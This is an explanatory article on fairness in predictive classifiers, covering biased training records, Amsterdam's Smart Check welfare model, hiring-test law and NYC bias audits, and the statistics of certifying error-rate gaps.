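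Suppose 200 of a bank's younger applicants would repay, 100 with high scores and 100 with low scores. In the past the bank lent to all of the high scorers but only 25 of the low scorers, so it knows of 125 repayers. A rule that selects the high scorers appears to have a TPR of 100 in 125, or 80 per cent, but its true TPR is 100 in 200, or 50 per cent. Now suppose 200 of the older applicants would also repay, with the same scores, and the bank lent to all 200.

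| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers with high scores | 100 | 100 |
| Repayers with low scores | 100 | 100 |
| Low-scoring repayers who got a loan in the past | 25 | 100 |
| Apparent TPR if the bank selects high scorers | 80% | 50% |
| True TPR | 50% | 50% |

An auditor would report a 30-point gap in favour of younger applicants, although the rule approves repayers in both age groups at the same rate. If the bank closed this apparent gap by approving a random 60 per cent of older low scorers, the older group's TPR would rise to 80 per cent, while the younger group's true TPR would stay at 50 per cent. This would create a real gap against younger applicants, to whom the bank had already been stricter.

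### Why the old bias returns

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call such a gap residual unfairness and list several kinds of decision where it could arise. Child welfare agencies, for example, train models on the cases that caseworkers chose to investigate, and courts learn whether defendants fail to appear only for those they release.

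For each group, take the true TPR minus the apparent TPR and call the difference Δ. If the bank has made the apparent TPRs equal, then

true TPR (older) − true TPR (younger) = Δ (older) − Δ (younger).

In the example this is 0 − (−0.30), or 30 percentage points. The sign depends on which repayers are missing from the records. Suppose that, at every threshold, older repayers in the records score lower than older repayers in general, and younger repayers in the records score higher than younger repayers in general. Kallus and Zhou prove that any classifier adjusted to equal opportunity on those records then disadvantages younger repayers, unless it selects everybody or nobody. They say the older group had more "benefit of the doubt", because the bank lent to more of its low scorers.

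That condition is rarely realistic, because a sensible lender prefers high scorers in every group. Kallus and Zhou therefore prove a weaker version, in which the records overstate TPR for both groups, but by more for one of them throughout a range of thresholds. A classifier with thresholds in that range disadvantages the group with the larger overstatement. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, this happened whenever the apparent TPR was between 58 and 95 per cent.

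The same reasoning applies to FPR, with negatives in place of positives. Equalised odds can therefore fail because of how past decisions treated either positives or negatives.

### What the theorem assumes about past decisions

The proof requires past decisions to have distorted the groups' scores differently, in one of the ways just described, but the decisions need not have been prejudiced. In the simulation, the past lender approved each applicant with a probability equal to their true chance of repaying, and the adjusted classifiers still disadvantaged the group with worse scores.

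If past decisions depended only on a person's group, no residual gap appears. Even if police searched one group twice as often as another, the records would give the right TPR and FPR for both if police picked people at random within each group. More generally, the error rates are right if the records differ from the whole population only by a group-wise base-rate shift. A bank that chooses borrowers by their features usually produces a covariate shift instead, so its records can give the wrong rates.

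An auditor can't easily predict which group will be disadvantaged. Kallus and Zhou deleted the 10% of customers with the lowest incomes from a credit-card dataset. Over a range of thresholds, classifiers adjusted on the remaining customers disadvantaged younger people. When they instead deleted the 10% with the lowest income per dependant, the classifiers disadvantaged older people.

Correcting the error rates also requires assuming that past decisions were unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features. A borrower who got a loan must be as likely to repay it as a refused applicant with the same recorded features would have been. This assumption fails if, for example, a loan officer relied on an interview and wrote nothing down, or the most reliable applicants borrowed elsewhere.

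When the assumption holds, an auditor can give more weight to groups that are under-represented in the records. The bank in the example lent to one in four of its younger low-scoring repayers, so each of the 25 counts as four, and the TPR becomes 100 in 200, the correct value. The bank could calculate these weights from its old applications because it kept the ones it refused. But if it had never lent to low scorers, no weighting could recover their outcomes.

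### New York police stops

New York's stop, question and frisk programme allowed officers to stop people they reasonably suspected of a crime. Its records cover only the people who were stopped, so Kallus and Zhou combined them with census data to estimate error rates for the whole city. In 2011 officers stopped about 600,000 people, and about 90 per cent of the stops produced no evidence of a crime.

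Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then imagined the police using it to decide whom to stop. They used the recorded stops to adjust two versions of the model, one for equal error rates among innocent people only and the other for equalised odds. They then reweighted the stops to match each police precinct's population and racial make-up.

| | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalised odds | People with weapons missed, equalised odds |
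|---|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the recorded stops | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| Black, whole city | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, whole city | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic, whole city | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| White, whole city | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Other, whole city | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Under both adjustments, innocent white people were less likely to be targeted than innocent people in any other group. Equalised odds reduced the largest gap from 9 points to 7, which Kallus and Zhou attribute to its heavier use of randomisation. It also left the police more likely to miss armed white people than armed people in any other group.

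The figures for the whole city are estimates that depend on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped were typical of everyone in their other features. These included officers' reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement", which people who were not stopped presumably showed less often. The individual percentages are therefore doubtful. The test is better evidence that a correction based on stops can fail when police patrol some precincts much more heavily than others.

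### Amsterdam's choice of measure

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators could ask for an applicant's bank statements, summon them to meetings or visit their home. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated.

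Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it had no investigation outcomes for people whom caseworkers had approved without investigating. The training data also differed greatly from ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

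To judge fairness, the city used the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure differs from the FPR because it also depends on the group's base rate:

share of the group wrongly flagged = (1 − π) × FPR.

Lighthouse Reports published figures by nationality for the original model, and the base rates and TPRs below can be calculated from them. A positive here is an application that needed investigation.

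| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 35% | 53% |
| TPR | 44% | 59% |
| FPR | 26% | 44% |
| PPV | 60% | 67% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |

The gap was 4 points on the city's measure and 18 points in FPR. With these base rates, a model that wrongly flagged the same share of each group would still have an FPR about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. People who had filled in their forms correctly would then be more likely to be investigated if they were not Dutch. The city's measure would also shift if a group's base rate changed, even if the error rates stayed the same.

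It does have the practical advantage that an auditor can calculate it from the flagged applications and the size of each group, without knowing how many unflagged applications contained errors. The FPR and TPR both require that missing number.

### Correcting the training data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also examined its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants.

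The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, and kept the same threshold, a score of 0.56, for everyone. Nationality was not among the model's 15 features. Among past cases that had needed investigation, the city gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. In effect, this raised the base rate for Western nationals in the training data and lowered it for non-Western nationals.

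The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls that kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The theorems imply that a useful model can't close every gap when base rates differ, but they don't imply that narrowing one gap must widen another.

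Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected before the pilot that the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in particular postal codes, even if the correction removed the bias against migrants overall.

### The live pilot

Before the live test, the city stated in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

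The bias came back in the opposite direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also concluded that the model was no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to replace and led to more investigations instead of fewer.

The city's own project page, on openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account of the model. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has better evidence because it published counts for each group, while the city's page gives no figures. However, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned only totals. They also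 could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

Accounts also differ on how the city handled the applications. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed every application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening. According to the Algorithm Register, enforcement staff checked each flagged application, and the rest went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer one for investigation. If that is right, the city knew much less about errors in the applications the model did not flag.

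In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project manager, Paul de Koning, agreed that the city could not rule out discrimination but wanted about another year of testing. De Zwart had advised the city to stop, arguing that the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed the project since March 2022, partly because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had found bias in their decisions.

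### What caused the reversal

The model probably flagged so many applicants because positives were far more common in its training data than among ordinary applicants, which made its scores too high and the threshold of 0.56 too low. If the true base rate was 7 per cent instead of 50, and nothing else differed, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

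Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Selective records may have contributed, but nobody can use Kallus and Zhou's theorem to determine this without outcomes for people the city never investigated. The correction may also have gone too far. The experts had re-investigated only the applications that the original model flagged, so when the retrained model flagged different ones, the city may have had no reliable outcomes to test it against. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, and with so few applications, some of the change could be due to chance. The pilot's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, which might mean that the model reproduced the caseworkers' habits or that the people checking its flags shared them, but this is also conjecture.

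### Decisions that change the outcome

Even complete records can mislead if a decision changes the outcome being predicted. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that a model can lose its fairness this way even when it is used on the population it was trained on. Suppose a hospital predicts readmissions in the earlier groups A and B, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent and a common operating point of (0.3, 0.7). It then gives the selected patients extra care, which prevents half of their readmissions. In A, 35 of the 70 correctly selected patients are not readmitted and now count as false positives, and in B the same happens to 14 of 28. The base rates fall to 33 and 13 per cent. TPR falls to 54 per cent in both groups, but FPR rises to 48 per cent in A and only 36 per cent in B, so equalised odds fails although the care works equally well in both groups. More recent work,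 such as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, considers people who change their own behaviour in response to a classifier. For decisions like the hospital's, *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* recommends counterfactual criteria, which here would compare patients by what would have happened without the extra care. By those criteria both groups are still at (0.3, 0.7), but the hospital has to estimate those outcomes for every patient it treated.

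## Hiring tests: the law on group cut-offs and what bias audits measure

Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, so an auditor of a hiring test faces the same gap in the records as an auditor of police stops or welfare checks. New York City's law on hiring software avoids this gap by having auditors compare selection rates instead of outcomes. An employer that found unequal error rates could not fix them with a separate threshold for each race or sex, because federal law has banned such thresholds since 1991. The US government used them itself in the 1980s.

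### Race-adjusted scores in the 1980s

The US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, tested applicants with its General Aptitude Test Battery. It converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other), and local offices referred applicants in order of these percentiles. For one family of jobs, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile. An office that referred everyone above that percentile was in effect using raw-score cut-offs of 283 for black applicants and 327 for white applicants.

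A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the system in 1989. Its *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* compares two ideas of fairness. Under the first, people with the same score should perform equally well on the job on average, whatever their group. This is close to predictive parity. Under the second, people who perform equally well should have the same distribution of scores in every group, which is equalised odds applied to scores. The committee noted that a test can satisfy both only if it predicts perfectly or if scores and performance are distributed identically in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem about risk scores 27 years later.

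The committee illustrated the conflict using data on 136 carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work. The rates below come from the committee's counts, with good workers as the positives.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 of 71 | 8 of 16 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 of 20 | 5 of 29 |
| Base rate | 78% | 36% |
| Selection rate | 76% | 29% |
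| TPR | 85% | 50% |
| FPR | 45% | 17% |
| PPV | 87% | 62% |

The test was unfair to white carpenters by the first idea, because those who passed were more likely to be good workers than the black carpenters who passed. It was also unfair to black carpenters by the second idea, because half of the good workers among them failed. The sample is small, the committee chose the cut-offs arbitrarily, and the supervisors' ratings may have been biased.

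### The argument from unequal error rates

The committee thought that the test, if anything, slightly overpredicted black applicants' performance. But it predicted poorly for everybody, with an average correlation of about 0.3 between scores and supervisors' ratings. A weak test wrongly rejects many able people with low scores, and such people are more common in a group with a lower average score. This happens to low scorers of any race, but the committee thought it unfair that groups already harmed by discrimination should bear more of the test's mistakes.

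Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had used similar error rates to argue that the government should drop the system. The committee rejected his claim that the test underpredicted black workers' performance, but agreed that the errors were unfairly distributed. It recommended adjusting the scores rather than dropping the system.

Its preferred adjustments caused little loss. In one calculation, the average minority score was 0.9 standard deviations below the majority average, and offices referred 20 per cent of majority applicants.

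| Referral in order of | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4% | 0.22 |
| Percentile within the group | 20% | 0.20 |
| Score adjusted for equal performance | 19% | 0.20 |

Within-group percentiles aim at demographic parity, and the adjustment for equal performance aims at equalised odds. They give almost the same result because the test is weak. Suppose the average scores of two groups differ by m, the correlation between score and performance is r, and a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. Average performance then differs by r·m, in standard deviations, and this difference accounts for r²·m of the gap in scores. The gap between equally good workers is therefore

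(1 − r²)·m.

At a correlation of 0.3, this is 91 per cent of the gap, so correcting for unequal error rates removes nearly all of the gap. At a correlation of 0.8, it would be only 36 per cent, and demographic parity would require a much larger adjustment than equalised odds.

The committee also found that one national adjustment did not suit every job. For each of 72 jobs, it set a hypothetical cut-off that half of the non-minority workers would pass. After the standard adjustment, 55 per cent of minority workers passed in the typical job. The gap in raw scores between the groups was under 0.65 standard deviations in a quarter of the jobs and over 1.10 in another quarter, more variation than chance would explain. Thresholds that equalise selection rates in a national sample can therefore fail to equalise them in a particular workplace, much as thresholds tuned in one state did on the census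 data.

Employers saw the percentiles without learning an applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. Applicants weren't told that the Employment Service had compared them only with their own group, and the committee called this omission deceptive. It proposed giving employers a second figure, the chance that an applicant would be an above-average worker. William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of civil rights at the Justice Department, objected to the adjustment itself, regarding it as intentional racial discrimination.

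### The 1991 ban

Two years later, Congress sided with Reynolds, with support from both parties and hardly any opposition. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added a ban to Title VII, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), an employer may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", "use different cutoff scores" for them or change their results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

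This rules out the method of Hardt and colleagues for hiring tests when any of those traits define the groups. Separate thresholds are different cut-off scores, and randomising doesn't help, because the probability of selection still depends on the applicant's group. The version for yes-or-no predictions also alters test results, because it changes a random share of them for one group. A lottery among near-equal candidates would not break this rule if every applicant with the same score had the same chance, but it couldn't equalise error rates the way the method does.

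Another provision from 1991 makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in any employment practice, even alongside other factors. So it might not help an employer to show that a model that ranks CVs isn't an "employment related test". Title VII doesn't cover age or disability, which have their own laws.

The same Act also codified disparate impact in Title VII. An employer can be liable for a neutral practice that has unequal effects on protected groups, unless it shows that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. It can also be liable if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative with less impact. An employer whose test rejects far more black applicants than white ones may therefore have to justify or replace the test, but it can't adjust the scores by race.

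### What New York City's audits calculate

Local Law 144, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), describes the audit calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

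The law sets no minimum ratio. Readers usually compare the figure with the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under it, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has called the guideline a rule of thumb, and it isn't the legal test for discrimination.

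The audit has no data on who would have done the job well, so nobody can calculate a TPR, FPR or PPV from it. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these documents disparate impact audits, because they measure only that kind of bias, and only by race and sex.

Groups A and B from the earlier sections show what this leaves out. If a hiring tool puts both groups at the operating point (0.3, 0.7), it satisfies equalised odds. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, it selects 50 per cent of A and 38 per cent of B. The impact ratio is 0.76, which is under the four-fifths guideline. A more accurate tool with equal error rates does worse:

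| FPR and TPR in both groups | A selected | B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 50% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 0 and 1 (perfect) | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |

As prediction improves, the impact ratio approaches the ratio of the base rates. Among the carpenters, a test that passed every good worker and failed every poor one would have had an impact ratio of 0.46 for black workers.

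The ratio also changes with base rates because selection rates do. If the share of qualified people in B rose from 20 to 25 per cent, and nothing else about the applicants changed, the first tool's ratio would rise to 0.80. It would be 0.92 at 40 per cent and 0.68 at 10 per cent. An employer could therefore cross the guideline between yearly audits because a different mix of people applied.

Error rates can also differ between groups when the impact ratio is good. The lender with equal selection rates in the earlier example would have an impact ratio of 1, even though its TPR was 24 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B.

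For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can understate the disparity between groups if an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and their averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent of all applicants, the ratio between the two groups' interview rates is 0.60.

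### Published audits and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues searched for all audits up to November 2024 and found 116, published in 44 reports. The employers included only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. The small number doesn't prove that employers broke the law, because each employer largely decides whether its software is covered. They found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

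Just over half of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. But the figures are often unreliable:

- In 54 per cent of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.
- At least 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random.
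- Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an audit can contain few or none of the applicants to the company that publishes it.
- 83 per cent of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Missing group labels can change an impact ratio a great deal. Suppose the tool selected 76 of the 200 people known to be in B, but the auditor has no group label for another 50 applicants. If all 50 belonged to B, the tool could have selected between 76 and 126 of 250 people in B. With A's selection rate still at 50 per cent, B's impact ratio could be between 0.61 and 1.01. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the method assigns all the unlabelled applicants to one group at a time. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to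 28 per cent.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75 per cent never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits with fewer mistakes, but the audits would still not include error rates.

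### Federal policy since April 2025

Federal agencies have meanwhile withdrawn from disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281; JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the government, told the EEOC that its guidelines on hiring tests, which contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal results even if it did not intend them.

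The EEOC then withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. By October 2026 it had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines themselves, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Education Department has also dropped disparate impact as a standard for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

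Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. Workers can still sue under Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer that stopped checking its selection rates would therefore be taking a legal risk.

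New York's audits don't depend on the federal guidelines either, because the city defines the impact ratio itself. But they take their racial categories from the workforce reports employers send to the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending those reports (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*), so the city may eventually have to define the categories too.

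The Supreme Court may change the law further. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case from Montgomery County, Maryland, where parents say a race-neutral admissions policy for selective middle schools deliberately disadvantages Asian American children. A court had dismissed the case because Asian American students were not under-represented relative to their share of applicants (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The ruling could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

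### Which corrections the law allows

The wording of the 1991 ban makes separate cut-offs by race or sex on a hiring test hard to defend. The dispute over what an employer may do earlier, when it chooses or trains a model, is harder to settle.

On the stricter view, any step an employer takes because of race is unequal treatment, even if its aim is to reduce a disparity. Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) gives this view some support. A city threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a lawsuit over black and Hispanic candidates' low pass rates. The Supreme Court held that this unlawfully discriminated against the white candidates who had passed. The Office of Legal Counsel's argument raises a similar concern about disparate impact law itself. If unequal results expose an employer to lawsuits, its easiest defence may be to make the results equal by race.

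Defenders of disparate impact reply that the law calls for better tests rather than equal results. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal standard for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson accuse the Office of Legal Counsel of misdescribing how the standard of proof works. The text of Title VII supports them, since unequal rates alone don't make an employer liable if it can justify the test. The statute also doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. But it does require an employer to consider alternatives with less impact, which is difficult without comparing results by group.

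Some officials have read the 1991 ban narrowly. The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) concluded that it didn't prohibit expanded certification, a state procedure that could add candidates from under-represented groups to the list of people considered for a state job. The opinion drew partly on the debates in Congress, where Senator Edward Kennedy had said that the minimum passing score should not vary by race or sex. The National Academy committee had suggested a similar compromise, in which an office would refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted scores. That would be harder to defend under the ban because some people would still have qualified through scores adjusted by race.

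The legality of a correction can depend on its form. In the earlier example of groups C and D, a lender could approve the same people with separate thresholds or with a model that looked only at savings. If the groups were races and savings were a job qualification, an employer that used separate thresholds would break the 1991 ban, while one that used only the qualification would select the same people by applying one rule to everybody. A challenger could still argue that race had motivated the choice of model, but would have a weaker case, especially if the qualification mattered for the job.

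### Lending and the European Union

Group thresholds face similar obstacles in American lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and its regulations generally stop them from asking applicants for either, with exceptions such as mortgages. A lender that used the method of Hardt and colleagues could break the rules both by collecting this information and by using it. As in hiring, a lender might instead look for a model with smaller disparities and apply one threshold to everyone. Lenders that don't look for such a model now have less reason to fear federal action. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against many non-bank lenders, gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026.

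The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with the need for group data. It classes software for hiring and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they have safeguards in place. This lets a developer measure error rates by ethnic group, but it doesn't authorise an employer to set a different threshold for each group. EU equality law governs that and generally prohibits treating individuals differently by race or sex, with limited exceptions for positive action.

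The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

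## Certifying a deployed classifier: the evidence an audit needs

New York's hiring auditors see no outcomes, and most other auditors see too few. But even with the score, group and true outcome of every applicant, an auditor could calculate every TPR, FPR and PPV exactly and still be unable to tell whether the score was unfair. Hardt and colleagues prove this with the two situations mentioned earlier, in which either language or wealth shapes the score but the statistics are identical.

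### Two causes, one set of statistics

Take two equally large groups of loan applicants, E and F. In E, 88 per cent would repay, and in F, 12 per cent would.

In the first situation, the lender has a number that summarises each applicant's financial record. In both groups, this number averages 1 among repayers and −1 among defaulters, with a standard deviation of 1. The lender also knows a trait, such as the language spoken at home, that matches group membership exactly and is coded as 1 for group E and −1 for group F. The most accurate score is the sum of these two numbers.

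In the second situation, the lender knows only each applicant's wealth, and the chance of repaying depends on wealth alone. Group E is richer on average. The most accurate score is wealth, which has the same distribution within each group as the score in the first situation.

An applicant with a score of 0.5 has a 73 per cent chance of repaying, in either group and either situation. In the first situation, an applicant from E gets this score with a record of −0.5, while one from F needs a record of 1.5, which looks like profiling. In the second situation, applicants from E and F with this score are equally rich.

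The score violates equalised odds in both situations, because repayers average 2 in E and 0 in F. Subtracting 1 from every score in E and adding 1 to every score in F corrects this in both. In the first situation, the correction removes group membership from the decision and leaves the financial record. In the second, it brings group membership into the decision by putting an applicant from F two points ahead of an equally rich applicant from E, which Hardt and colleagues call a form of "corrective discrimination".

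Access to the features doesn't help much, because an auditor who saw all three would find that wealth always equals the record plus the trait, which fits either explanation. To choose between them, the auditor has to know what the features mean and which of them affect repayment. Hardt and colleagues therefore warn that passing their test is not conclusive "proof of fairness", and they treat failing it as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof of unfairness.

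### How many outcomes an audit needs

An audit can still certify that two error rates are close, if it has enough data. For the difference between two groups' TPRs, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[TPR_A(1 − TPR_A)/n_A + TPR_B(1 − TPR_B)/n_B],

where n is the number of positives in each group. With a TPR near 0.7 in both groups, this gives:

| Positives in each group | Margin of error for the TPR gap | People needed in each group if the base rate is 20% |
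|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9 points | 1,000 |
| 650 | ±5 points | 3,250 |
| 4,000 | ±2 points | 20,000 |
| 16,000 | ±1 point | 80,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. When positives are rare, the TPR gap is harder to measure than the FPR gap. The 20,000 people in the third row include 16,000 negatives, enough to measure a gap between FPRs near 0.3 to within one point. If the smaller group has only 200 positives, the margin for the TPR gap can't fall below about six points, however many people the auditor adds to the other group.

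These figures assume that the auditor has a random sample with a known outcome for everyone in it. A lender that sees repayment only from its own borrowers can't provide such a sample.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, show how much sampling error can affect measured fairness. They trained one model on each of eight data sets, then measured each model's fairness 10,000 times on random samples of 1,000 people. The measured gaps varied widely, especially for home-equity credit applications, although neither the model nor the population had changed.

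### Auditing a coin

With a randomised threshold, the auditor would ideally see each person's chance of selection as well as the decision. In the earlier example, the lender used a coin to bring group A to a TPR of 0.7. Half of A's positives were certain to get a loan, 40 per cent had an even chance and 10 per cent had none. An auditor who sees one decision for each of 200 such positives can estimate A's TPR to within 6.4 points. If the lender discloses the chances, the margin falls to 4.6 points. If it doesn't, querying the classifier ten times for each person gives a margin of 4.8 points.

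One decision per person is therefore enough for an unbiased estimate, but the result is hard to reproduce. If a second auditor submitted the same 200 people, the classifier's randomisation alone could raise or lower the measured TPR by more than four percentage points.

Checking the random draw itself takes more work, because an auditor needs about 100 queries to confirm that one applicant's chance of approval is 50 per cent, give or take ten points. Repeated queries don't help if the lender has replaced the draw with a hash of the applicant's record, because the same record always gets the same answer. The auditor also has to know whether the lender draws once for each applicant or once for a whole batch. If it draws once per batch, even 1,000 decisions from one batch reveal the result of only one draw.

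### Four proposals

Several researchers have designed formal audit procedures. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether the gap between groups is zero. Pitsiorlas and colleagues query a system one case at a time until the evidence is clear. Ehyaei and colleagues calculate how large the gap could become if people's features changed slightly. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider a company that wants to replace its model after the audit.

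| | What a pass certifies | Main assumptions | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | the data do not show a gap | a random sample with known outcomes | 95% intervals contained the true value 94 to 95% of the time |
| Pitsiorlas and colleagues | the gap is within a tolerance among the people in the audit pool | known groups, and known outcomes for equal opportunity | 70 to 80% of equal opportunity audits on Adult reached no verdict |
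| Ehyaei and colleagues | the gap is within a tolerance in every nearby population | fixed base rates and group sizes; fixed decisions | the worst-case estimate usually exceeded the true gap |
| Ajarra and Basu | the new model has nearly the same selection rate gap as the old one | an unchanged population; a known set of possible new models | with 1,000 records, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 on student data |

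Tang and colleagues give every record a weight and look for the most equal weights that would make the gap zero. If the weights have to be very unequal, a true gap of zero is implausible. In simulations, their confidence intervals were more reliable than those from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the data many times. The bootstrap's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 89 to 93 per cent of the time. However, the simulations measured prediction error within groups, not gaps in TPR or FPR.

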